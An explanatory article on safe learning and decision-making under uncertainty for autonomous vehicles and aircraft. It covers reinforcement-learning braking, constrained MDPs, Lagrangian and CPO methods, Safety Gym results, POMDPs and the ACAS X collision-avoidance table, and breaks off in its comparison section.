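# Safe decision-making under uncertainty for autonomous vehicles and aircraft: avoiding costly mistakes while learning

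## What does it mean for a car or an aircraft to learn, and why are its mistakes costly?

An autonomous car, drone or aircraft chooses its own steering, braking or thrust from sensor readings. For most of the history of automatic control, engineers have written the rules for those choices by hand. A machine learns when a computer works out the rules from experience instead. Safe decision-making under uncertainty is the branch of engineering concerned with machines that must act on incomplete knowledge when some possible errors would injure or kill people. It draws on control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, which derives guarantees from a model of the machine, and on machine learning, which starts from data. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual machine learning methods for robots as highly adaptable but lacking formal guarantees.

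### A car that learns to brake

Automatic braking is a simple decision with serious consequences. A car can hit someone if it brakes too late, but if it brakes too early it will stop for every person standing on a kerb. It must also act on what it detects. *Autonomous Braking and Throttle System* (2020) notes that when an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, its system had detected the victim early but still failed to act.

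Most conventional braking systems follow a hand-written rule for each situation. In *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017) replaced those rules with a learned one for a simulated car that meets a single pedestrian on a straight urban road. Every tenth of a second, the car's computer receives the *state*, which consists of the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position for the last five time steps. It then selects one of four *actions*: no braking, or braking at 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 m/s² (the last is about the most that tyres can deliver on dry tarmac). The *policy*, here a neural network, is the rule that maps the state to the action. After each action, the simulator returns a *reward*, a number that scores the result.

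These pieces make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by its states, its actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, the reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is a good reason to include several of the pedestrian's past positions in the state, since one position does not show whether the pedestrian is walking.

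The designer has to choose the reward, and the choice settles how the car will behave. Chae and colleagues used

r = −(αd² + β)·Δv − (ηv² + λ)·[collision]

where d is the distance to the pedestrian, Δv the speed that the car sheds in this step and v its current speed. The last bracket equals 1 if the car comes within 3 m of a crossing pedestrian, which counts as a collision, and 0 otherwise. With their constants (α = 0.001, β = 0.1, η = 0.01, λ = 100), one step of full braking costs about 1.7 points at 40 m and 0.12 points at 5 m, so the car has a reason not to brake too soon. A collision at 10 m/s costs 101 points. Chae and colleagues included the speed term so that the car would slow down even when it could no longer avoid the crash. With these weights the term adds fewer than 3 points at the top starting speed of 60 km/h, and a designer who cared more about the difference between a slow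 collision and a fast one would have to raise η.

Nobody tells the computer the right action for each state. In *reinforcement learning* it tries actions, observes the rewards and states that follow, and revises the policy. The method in this case, deep Q-learning, estimates a number Q(s,a) for each state and action: the total discounted reward to expect after taking a in s and acting as well as possible from then on. The basic update after each step is

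Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + κ·[r + γ·max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The square bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which is the reward received plus the best estimate available in the next state. The step size κ sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. A collision therefore lowers the estimate for the last tenth of a second before it, then for the tenth before that, until "no braking" has a low estimate while the pedestrian is still 20 m away.

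The policy needed repeated collisions with simulated pedestrians to learn, but these were so rare among its stored experiences that training did not settle at first. Chae and colleagues therefore added a separate "trauma memory", with room for 1,000 collision records, and drew ten of them into every training batch alongside 32 ordinary experiences. With the trauma memory, the total reward levelled off after about 2,000 practice episodes; without it, the policy kept fluctuating. In 10,000 test trials at each warning time, the car hit nobody who stepped out with more than 1.5 seconds' warning, and full braking could not have prevented the remaining collisions.

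### Trying things out, at ten decisions a second

A learner *exploits* when it takes the action that looks best on its present estimates and *explores* when it takes an action partly to learn what that action does, and these two aims conflict. A car that only exploits may never discover that gentle braking from 30 m works better than hard braking from 15 m, because it never collects the data that would correct its low estimate of gentle braking. Reinforcement learners usually begin with random actions and improve from there, and Brunke and colleagues point out that exploring can mean taking unsafe actions. In a common method called epsilon-greedy, the learner takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε.

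If ε is 1% in a car that makes ten decisions a second, the car makes a random decision every ten seconds on average, or 360 an hour. A four-second approach to a pedestrian contains 40 decisions, and the chance that at least one of them is random is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Many of these would do no harm, since a tenth of a second of wrong braking changes the speed by less than 1 m/s. But at 60 km/h the car travels 1.7 m in that time, and a random decision is as likely near a pedestrian as on an empty road. Cutting ε to 0.01% does not solve the problem. One car would still make a random decision about every 17 minutes, a fleet of 1,000 cars would make one about every second, and each car would gather exploratory data a hundred times more slowly.

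Feldbaum (1960) stated this conflict for control theory in *Dual control theory. I*, which introduced *dual control* and posed the problem of designing a statistically optimal dual controller. The inputs of such a controller both steer the system and reveal how it responds. *Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026) contrasts dual control with reinforcement learning. Dual control explicitly values an exploratory action by its effect on later uncertainty and performance, while random exploration, such as tapping the brakes at random, has no such justification. Dual control is computationally demanding because the controller has to carry forward its uncertainty about the model as well as the state, and exact solutions are feasible only for relatively small problems.

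In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) derived an explicit solution for one such problem, a linear system in which the designer knows how the state evolves without input but not how it responds to input. This is like knowing how a car coasts but not how it responds to the brakes. In his simulated example, the controller does nothing for three time steps because exploring is not yet worthwhile. It then randomises its input for a single step, and the estimate of the unknown response quickly becomes accurate. This takes far less exploration than making a random move every ten seconds. However, the theorem only bounds the expected total of deviations and control effort, and does not account for forbidden regions, of which a car on a public road has many.

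### What more data can cure

Exploration is worth a risk only if there is something to learn. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) gives a braking problem in which exploration can resolve some of the uncertainty but not all of it. A car approaches a wall from a distance D, and its brakes produce a fixed but unknown deceleration θ. From speed v it needs v²/(2θ) metres to stop, so the highest safe speed is √(2Dθ).

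Ignorance of θ is *model uncertainty*, also called epistemic uncertainty. It comes from lack of knowledge, and more data reduces it. Each stop yields one noisy measurement of the deceleration. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the average of n measurements has a standard error of σ/√n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The noise in a single reading is *chance variation*, also called aleatoric uncertainty, and it is as large on the thousandth stop as on the first. The pedestrian in Chae and colleagues' simulator is a clearer example of chance variation. During training, this pedestrian crosses or stays put with equal probability. Even after a learner has established that probability over thousands of encounters, it cannot tell what the next pedestrian will do.

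The two kinds of uncertainty call for different remedies. Suppose that D is 40 m and the engineer knows only that θ lies between 5 and 9 m/s². The highest safe speed is 20 m/s (72 km/h) with the weakest plausible brakes and nearly 27 m/s (97 km/h) with the strongest. If the real brakes are better than the weakest plausible ones, test stops can show that the car may safely go faster than 20 m/s. More encounters of the same kind do not help with a pedestrian who may or may not step out, so the car has to go slower or leave more room. The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what the machine measures. If a camera detects which way the pedestrian is looking, the car could learn to predict part of what had seemed random.

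### Errors that nobody can take back

Suppose the car in the wall problem tries 24 m/s to see what happens. It stops in 32 m if θ is 9, but it needs 57.6 m if θ is 5, and then no later decision can prevent a crash. Saligrama calls such a step *commitment*, meaning the first action after which no safe continuation remains under a model that is still plausible. The car would find out that θ is too low only by braking, when it is too late to stop in time. If it approaches at 18 m/s instead, it stops before the wall under every plausible θ, and the stop still improves its estimate.

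An error is *recoverable* if the machine can still return to a safe condition, though with some delay, discomfort or wear, and *irreversible* if it cannot. An irreversible error need not involve people. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot that permanently damages its hardware by exceeding its torque limit once. Recovery is harder for aircraft than for cars, because a car can often pull over if its system is uncertain, while an aeroplane has to keep flying until it lands.

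Training in a simulator hides the distinction, because the simulator resets after each crash. The reward can hide it too. On Chae and colleagues' scale, a collision at 10 m/s loses 101 points and a tenth of a second of hard braking at 40 m loses 1.7. A policy therefore earns more expected reward by skipping that braking whenever the resulting collision risk is below about 1 in 60. No road authority would accept that trade, but it follows from scoring death and inconvenience on the same scale and adding them up.

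### Where the learning happens

The cost of an exploratory mistake depends on where the machine makes it, and so does the guarantee that engineers need.

*Before deployment*, engineers train a policy in a simulator, on a test track or from recorded driving, and then freeze it. A crash in the simulator uses a little computer time. Only the finished policy needs a guarantee, and failures during training do not matter.

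*Between software releases*, vehicles in service collect data while their policy stays fixed. Engineers train a new version on the data and send it to the fleet, as robotaxi companies do. No car needs to experiment on the road, but a new version can do worse in situations the old one handled well. The safety guarantee therefore has to cover both the new policy and the change from the old one.

When a vehicle learns *during operation*, its controller changes while the vehicle is moving. Brunke and colleagues call this online adaptation, as distinct from offline learning, which updates the controller only after a trial ends. Designers of adaptive flight control tried it early, and the lecture slides *Adaptive Control* (2018) list the 1967 crash of the X-15 rocket plane among the disasters of that period. A guarantee for the final policy is not enough, because every intermediate version also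 drives or flies the vehicle. Saligrama therefore defines safe adaptive control by a guarantee on the learning trajectory itself, which must hold under every model that was plausible at the start.

Most vehicles on the road today learn before deployment and between releases, not while they drive. Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of safe reinforcement learning as meeting the safety constraints during training as well as deployment. The requirement during training would be essential for a car that learned on the street, but it is stricter than necessary for a policy that trains in a simulator.

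### The conditions under which a guarantee holds

The *operating domain* of a system is the documented set of roads, weather, speeds or flight conditions for which it is designed and approved. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in which a system trained and those it meets in operation. Mathematically, the states in training and operation come from different probability distributions. A vehicle usually meets distribution shift when it leaves its operating domain, but the shift can also occur within the domain.

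The braking policy could easily encounter distribution shift. Its training covered starting speeds of 10 to 60 km/h and one pedestrian at a time, who either stood still or crossed at 2 to 4 m/s. An ordinary adult walks at about 1.4 m/s, slower than anyone who crossed the road in the simulator. So even if a regulator approved the policy only for straight city streets below 60 km/h, which might look reasonable given its training, the first person to walk across the road could fall outside the training distribution. The network would still return one of its four brake commands, and its Q estimates would not indicate that they were extrapolations.

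Shift can also build up over time. Brakes wear, and electric scooters appear on streets that had none when engineers collected the data. The policy itself can also cause shift. A car that brakes earlier than its predecessor approaches a crossing more slowly, and some pedestrians who would have waited for the old car will step out in front of the new one.

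## How is a limit on risk written into the learning objective, and does training obey it?

The braking policy could trade collisions against late braking because a single number scored both. A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps them apart. It adds a second signal to the MDP, the cost c(s,a), and a limit on how much of it the policy may incur. The theory goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, and Kushwaha and colleagues give the usual form:

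maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ)] ≤ d

Here π is the policy, E is the average over random outcomes, J is the expected total reward, J_c is the expected total cost and d is the *cost budget*. For the braking car, the cost c could be 1 in each time step when the car is within 3 m of a crossing pedestrian, and 0 otherwise. A designer can add more costs, each with its own budget.

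OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer sets an acceptable collision rate rather than a fixed fine, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

Discounting makes later collisions count for less than earlier ones. At γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a collision one minute into the trip counts for about 1/400 as much as an immediate one, which is hard to justify when people could be injured. Gu, Yang and colleagues list the average cost per step as an alternative to discounting in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and many experiments add up the undiscounted costs of an episode of fixed length.

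### Four limits, two policies

Limiting average harm is only one way to limit risk. Suppose policy A causes exactly 1 unit of harm on every trip, like a car that always clips the kerb. Policy B causes none on 99% of trips and 60 units on the other 1%, like a car that usually parks perfectly but occasionally has a serious crash.

*Expected cost* is 1 for A and 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 for B. A budget of 0.8 therefore admits B and excludes A.

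A *chance constraint* limits the probability that the total cost reaches some threshold C: P(Σc ≥ C) ≤ δ. With C = 10 and δ = 5%, both policies pass. Tightening δ to 0.5% excludes B. Lowering C to 1 with δ at 5% excludes A instead, because A reaches that threshold on every trip. The constraint doesn't depend on how far the cost exceeds C, so B would pass or fail in the same cases if its crashes cost 6,000.

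*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the mean cost of the worst fraction α of outcomes. The worst 5% of B's trips consist of the 1% that cost 60 and another 4% that cost nothing, so B's CVaR at α = 5% is (0.01 × 60 + 0.04 × 0)/0.05 = 12. A's is 1. CVaR equals the mean at α = 100% and approaches the worst case as α shrinks. A has the lower CVaR at any α below 60%.

A *worst-case* criterion, which Kushwaha and colleagues trace to work by Heger in 1994, looks only at the most adverse outcome.

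| Measure of risk | Policy A | Policy B | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 0.6 | B |
| Probability that cost reaches 10 | 0 | 1% | A |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 1 | 12 | A |
| Worst case | 1 | 60 | A |

Limiting the worst case is rarely practical in traffic, though it seems the natural choice when lives are at stake. A pedestrian may always step out at the last moment, so the only policy with no collision in the worst case leaves the car parked. Chance constraints and CVaR are less extreme, but both depend on outcomes that seldom appear in the data. For example, policy B has a 37% chance of completing 100 trips without a crash, and it would then look perfect on every row of the table.

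Expected cost is the most widely adopted of these limits, according to *CRAX*, a recent benchmark (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026). One reason is that it is mathematically convenient. If x(s,a) is the discounted share of time a policy spends in state s taking action a, then expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. A standard linear programme can therefore find the best policy within the limit for a small problem with a known model.

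Altman showed that the best policy within the budget sometimes has to choose at random. Suppose that a slow trip has a cost of 0, a fast trip has a cost of 50, and the budget is 25. If driving fast earns more reward and the car has no speed in between, the optimal policy is to pick fast or slow with equal probability before each trip. Half of the trips then have twice the budgeted cost, but the constraint still holds because the average is 25.

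Trained policies can also have costs far above the mean in some episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs for a simulated car that drives to a series of goals among hazards. Under TRPO-Lagrangian, a common method that limits expected cost, the mean was 16.65, but the cost was at least 51 in one episode in ten and at least 64 in one in a hundred. A variant that limited CVaR reduced the mean to about 1, but the cost was still at least 39 in one episode in a hundred.

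### Letting the training find the price

A linear programme is out of reach for a neural network that drives from sensor readings. The usual substitute is *Lagrangian training*, which turns the constrained problem into ordinary reinforcement learning with an adjustable fine. It starts from the function

L(π,λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

We can treat λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, as the choice of an opponent who wants to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can push L down without limit by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, and the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L = J. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward among those within budget.

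For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, and the rest of L is the expected total of r − λc. The learner can thus train with any ordinary algorithm on the reward r − λc, in which λ is the price of one unit of cost. The opponent's move is just as simple. The slope of L with respect to λ is d − J_c, and a small step downhill gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

where η is a step size. Take a budget of 25, an observed cost of 65 and η = 0.01. Then λ rises by 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, and an unsafe step that used to be free now loses 0.4 points of reward. If the next batch of episodes costs 45, λ rises by another 0.2. If a later one costs 15, it falls by 0.1.

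This update raises λ only when the policy exceeds the budget, so a learner that starts with λ too low must break the limit during training. Suppose λ starts at zero and the policy comes within budget only once λ reaches 2. The excess costs must first add up to at least 2/0.01 = 200, which might mean five batches at a cost of 65 or twenty at 35.

A larger η shortens this phase but makes the policy overshoot more afterwards. When the cost has fallen back to 25, λ is at its peak, so the policy keeps becoming more cautious. Then λ gradually falls for as long as the cost stays under budget, possibly until the policy turns reckless again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this way of updating λ as integral control, in which a controller responds to the accumulated error. They damped the swings by adding two terms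 from classical control engineering, one that responds to the present excess and one that responds to how fast the cost is changing.

*CSPO* (2026) found in its experiments that a high initial multiplier often made the standard Lagrangian method overly cautious, while a low one could cause long violations or oscillating costs. Solving for the multiplier exactly would not help, because the multiplier would jump between extremes. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the exact solution is zero when the cost is below the limit and the largest permitted value when it is above.

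Road-vehicle controllers have the same problem. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) compares a new method with two Lagrangian ones. In the Lagrangian methods, the multiplier grew quickly when violations occurred, which made the policy updates larger, and the share of unsafe behaviour oscillated during training. The resulting policies were also unstable in vehicle-in-the-loop tests. But the comparison used a single random seed, so it is hard to tell how typical these runs were.

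### Would one large penalty do as well?

An engineer might reasonably ask why the method has to adjust the penalty for a crash instead of fixing it at a very large value. Good theory supports a fixed penalty. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proved that there is always a finite penalty that makes the optimal policy respect the safety constraints, and that larger penalties do not harm optimality.

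The penalty need not even be enormous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) contains an argument for finding its size. Suppose that rewards lie between r_min and r_max per step, that an unsafe action leads to a crash within H steps, and that the learner receives −C at every step after the crash. The unsafe action then yields at most r_max for H steps followed by −C for ever, whereas a safe action yields at least r_min for ever. Comparing the two discounted totals gives

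C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

If rewards are between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, and H = 20 (two seconds at ten decisions a second), any C above about 0.22 is enough.

But this derivation assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. On a real road, almost every action carries a small chance of a crash, and no penalty reduces that chance to zero while the car still moves. The size of the penalty then determines how much risk the car accepts per unit of reward, which the designer wanted to avoid choosing. Massiani and colleagues also acknowledge that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute.

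Guessing the size of the penalty works badly in practice. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. With a penalty of 1, the robot spent a great deal of time outside the zone, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. In theory, a larger penalty does not make the optimal policy worse, but a learner penalized for every early attempt may never find that policy.

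The range of workable penalties also varies between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed penalties from 0.3 to 1,000 in five tasks. The largest penalty that kept the average reward above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 in one navigation task, 10 for a simulated car and 30 for a simpler robot with a similar goal.

The objection still holds at the end of training. Once a Lagrangian method converges, its multiplier is a fixed penalty, and anyone who had known that value in advance could usually have trained the same policy with it. The method adds a search for the value. Ray, Achiam and Amodei also argue, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that accompanied Safety Gym, that fixed penalties do nothing to keep the learner safe during training. That is true, but a multiplier that rises only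 in response to violations has much the same weakness.

### A fresh price at every update

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to remove the delay. At each update, CPO searches only policies close to the current one and, among those it predicts will be within budget, picks the one with the highest predicted reward. This calculation also produces the right multiplier for that step, so CPO does not carry one over from the previous batch.

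The hard part is the prediction. All the data come from the current policy π_k, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that nobody can calculate a different policy's true cost from those data alone. CPO uses an approximation:

J_c(π_new) ≈ J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s,a)]/(1 − γ)

The *cost advantage* A_c(s,a) is the extra cost expected from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. The average covers the states that the old policy visits and the actions that the new policy would take there. It omits states that only the new policy reaches, such as those a car enters once it has learned to corner faster.

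CPO limits this error by keeping the new policy close to the old. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, may not exceed δ. Achiam and colleagues proved that the true cost then satisfies

J_c(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. This is a real guarantee for every update, not only for the last, but it is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so with a budget of 25 the bound is empty as soon as ε passes 0.054. A single state in which the new policy is noticeably more dangerous is enough for that.

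Function approximation weakens the guarantee further, because the theorem assumes an exact solution to each update. With a neural network, CPO uses linear approximations of reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the divergence, all estimated from a finite sample. An update can therefore leave the policy above the cost limit, in which case CPO takes a recovery step that reduces cost and ignores reward. Achiam and colleagues also built in a safety margin by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, which almost made up for the approximation errors.

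In the experiments, CPO held the cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method with the same kind of small steps often corrected too much or too little. For example, the four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method stayed roughly within the limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. The multiplier had suited its earlier, clumsy movement but was now much too low, and the cost rose sharply, faster than the multiplier could increase.

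### Safety Gym

Two years later, Ray and colleagues tested CPO and the Lagrangian methods on harder problems, the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym. These combine three simulated robots (a simple point, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged "Doggo"), three tasks (reach a goal, press a button, push a box) and two densities of obstacles. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot cannot memorise a route. An episode has 1,000 steps, and each step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone or touching a moving object, counts as 1 towards a limit of 25. The point and the car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds per environment.

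Ray and colleagues scored the final reward, the final excess over the cost budget, and the average cost over training, each relative to PPO, an unconstrained method. On average, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier ended with 2.6% of PPO's excess cost and TRPO-Lagrangian with 1.8%. CPO ended with 59% and failed to meet the budget in nearly all the environments. This reversed the 2017 result, and OpenAI's announcement called it surprising. But the comparison was not quite fair to CPO, because Ray and colleagues left out the failure predictor that had compensated for its errors.

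The Lagrangian methods obeyed the constraint but earned only 24% and 33% of PPO's reward, compared with 78% for CPO. With the Doggo robot, the Lagrangian version of PPO stayed close to the budget but earned no reward. A robot that hardly moves satisfies the constraint, so a benchmark that measured only constraint satisfaction would have ranked it near the top.

### Within budget at the end, over it on the way

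In the broadest of the recent comparisons, Tomilin and colleagues trained seven constrained methods for 500 million steps each on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, again with a budget of 25. They used ten random seeds because, in their tests, three seeds left an uncertainty of about 40% of the average score. That uncertainty is a reason to be cautious about the exact figures from Safety Gym. In the table, a win means the highest reward among the methods that ended within budget.

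| Method | How it treats cost | Ended within budget | Wins out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Lagrange multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| PPOPID | Multiplier with the damping of Stooke and colleagues | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows during violations | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Small steps with a bound on cost | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 |
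| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 25% | 1 |

So the plain multiplier is still the most reliable way to finish within budget, but it seldom gives the best policy. PPOSauté did poorly even though the same idea had brought the mean cost down to 0.22 in the Car Goal results of *Saute RL*, which suggests that a method's results in its own paper may not hold up in other tests. Results were worse when the methods had to learn from images. None of the four that Tomilin and colleagues tried this way learned anything meaningful in five of the eight tasks.

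These figures are for the finished policy. Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far four of the methods exceeded the budget during training, on the easiest level. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to run without breaking a speed limit. All four methods ended within budget, but three exceeded it during training, and P3O's average excess over the whole of training was larger than the budget. FOCOPS, the only one that did not exceed the budget, barely learned to run. In two of the navigation tasks, every method went noticeably over budget, since the robot first had to discover what was unsafe. The damped multiplier of Stooke and colleagues did better than the plain one wherever either broke the limit, but it did not eliminate the violations.

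Other recent experiments also found constraint violations. In *CAPSULE* (2026), TRPO-Lagrangian had the most violations of any method on a one-legged hopping robot, and it earned more reward because of them. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a more elaborate controller for the multiplier. It outperformed both the plain and the damped versions on a simulated racing car, but one of its settings still had a violation rate of 70%. The method in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tolerates unsafe states early in training and becomes stricter later. Neither of its versions found a policy within budget in two of the eight environments.

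This pattern arises because, as Ray and colleagues observe, a learner with no model of the world and no memory of old data has to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. This is tolerable in a simulator, but a car that trained this way on a public road would injure people while its multiplier was still converging to the right value.

Limits of this kind would be too loose even if training always met them. A limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 allows 250,000 unsafe steps over a run of 10 million. Aviation's numerical targets for catastrophic failures are many orders of magnitude stricter, and a learner cannot estimate such low rates from the few violations in a batch of episodes.

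In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) argue that a learner can stay within its limits throughout training without ending up with a worse policy, contrary to a once-common assumption. Their method keeps each successive policy on a path inside the constraints, and it performed better and enforced the limits more tightly than comparable methods. Another approach leaves the learning objective unchanged and uses a filter to correct dangerous actions before the machine carries them out. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that such filters can greatly reduce or even eliminate violations during training while matching the reward of constrained methods. A cost signal is not enough for methods meant to guarantee safety from the first action, because they need some information about a danger before encountering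 it.

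## How does a machine choose an action when it cannot see or predict everything?

A model describes how a situation may develop and how likely each development is, so a computer can plan to avoid a collision that has never happened. The machine still has to act on incomplete knowledge, because radar measurements are noisy, a parked van can hide a child, and it cannot predict exactly what pilots, drivers and pedestrians will do.

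An MDP covers only the unpredictability, since it takes the present state as known. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, covers both. It adds a set of observations and the probability P(o|s) of observing o in state s. The machine then chooses its action from a *belief state* b, a probability distribution over the situations it may be in. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

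b′(s′) ∝ P(o|s′) · Σ P(s′|s,a) b(s)

The sum over the old states s predicts how the situation has changed. The factor in front gives more weight to states that fit the observation, and ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1.

The *Bellman equation* defines the best choice:

V(b) = min over a of [c(b,a) + Σ P(o|b,a) V(b′)]

Here V(b) is the lowest expected cost from belief b onwards, c(b,a) is the expected immediate cost, and the sum averages over the observations that may follow. The equation splits a long problem into one decision and those that follow it, so a computer can start with the costs at the last step and work backwards to the first. Q-learning, which trained the braking policy, estimates the solution of a similar equation by trial and error. With a model, a computer can solve the equation without trial and error.

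### Alert now or wait

Suppose another aircraft, which engineers call the *intruder*, is on a collision course with probability b. The avoidance system can alert the pilot now or wait for one more measurement and then decide. In this invented example, an alert carries a penalty of 10 and a collision a penalty of 1,000. An early alert fails to prevent a collision 1% of the time, and a late alert fails 5% of the time. The measurement reads "closing" for 99% of the intruders on a collision course and for 10% of the harmless ones.

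The calculation starts with the last step. The average penalty at that step is 10 + 50b for an alert and 1,000b for staying silent, so the system should alert if b is above about 1%.

Suppose the belief is 5% at the first step. The probability that the next measurement will read "closing" is 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.45%. If it does, the belief rises to 34%, and the best action is to alert, with an expected cost of 27.1. If it does not, the belief falls to 0.06%, and the best action is to stay silent, with an expected cost of 0.6. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.1445 × 27.1 + 0.8555 × 0.6 = 4.4, compared with 10.5 for alerting at once. The system should wait, even though it would alert at the same belief if no further measurement were coming. For a belief b near this one, the expected cost is 1 + 68.4b for waiting and 10 + 10b for alerting at once, so an immediate alert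 is better only when b is above about 15%.

Waiting raises the probability of a collision from 0.05% to 0.30%, and it is the better choice only because a collision is penalized as heavily as 100 alerts. If the penalty for a collision were 10,000, alerting would be better, with an expected penalty of 15 compared with 31 for waiting. As with the braking car, the choice depends on the penalties the designer sets.

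### From hand-written rules to an optimised table

For decades, airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which chooses how to avoid another aircraft and is mandatory on large aircraft worldwide. It estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed. If that time and the projected miss distance are both small, TCAS compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after 5 seconds with an acceleration of 0.25 g. It picks the direction that gives more separation, and then the gentlest advisory that gives enough separation.

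Many special rules surround these steps. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, noted that nobody could still justify some of them, and that a recent correction to one part of the logic had unexpectedly affected other parts. The fixed assumption about pilots was also a weakness. Over Überlingen in 2002, TCAS issued a climb advisory to one crew and a descend advisory to the other. The first crew followed the air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead, and the two aircraft collided. Reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the logic did not allow for it.

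The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore formed a team to develop a successor, ACAS X. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how ACAS X replaces the rules with the solution of an MDP.

A state describes the positions and velocities of both aircraft. A simple model uses their relative altitude, their vertical speeds, the time to a potential collision, and the advisory in force. A realistic model may need 10 million states. The actions are to stay silent or to issue one of several vertical advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". The transition probabilities describe how both aircraft may move and how long the pilot may take to respond, which can vary widely. A near midair collision carries a large penalty and an advisory a small one, with extra penalties for reversing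 an advisory or demanding a faster climb or descent.

*Dynamic programming* then solves the Bellman equation backwards in time. The computer divides the states into a grid and begins at the moment of potential collision, where a state has a high cost if the aircraft are at the same altitude and zero cost otherwise. For each state and action one time step earlier, it averages the costs of the states that may follow and adds the cost of the action. It stores the results and moves back another step. The number of possible trajectories exceeds the number of particles in the universe, but the calculation took about 10 minutes on one processor thread of a 2012 desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB.

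The optimisation is done before flight. Once per second in flight, the system updates its belief from the sensors, looks up the scores in the table and issues the advisory with the best one. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, represents the belief as a set of weighted states and picks the action with the highest weighted average score, Σ b(s)Q(s,a) (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018, *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*).

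This average is a slightly optimistic approximation. The table holds scores for known states, so the average leaves out the cost of still being uncertain a second later. In the two-step example, the average would put the cost of waiting at 60b instead of 1 + 68.4b. The system would then wait at any belief below 20%, although it should alert from 15%.

Some of the optimised behaviour surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. Unlike TCAS, the table sometimes delays the alert when the two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, until it is clearer which will end up higher. An early guess might be wrong, and the advice would then have to be reversed.

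### Fewer alerts and fewer simulated collisions

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared the two systems on several sets of encounters. One set came from radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had alerted. These recordings contain very few near collisions, so another set came from a statistical model of US airspace, which can generate any number of realistic encounters. Other models covered particular procedures, such as approaches to parallel runways, and stress tests covered unlikely encounters that are hard to resolve.

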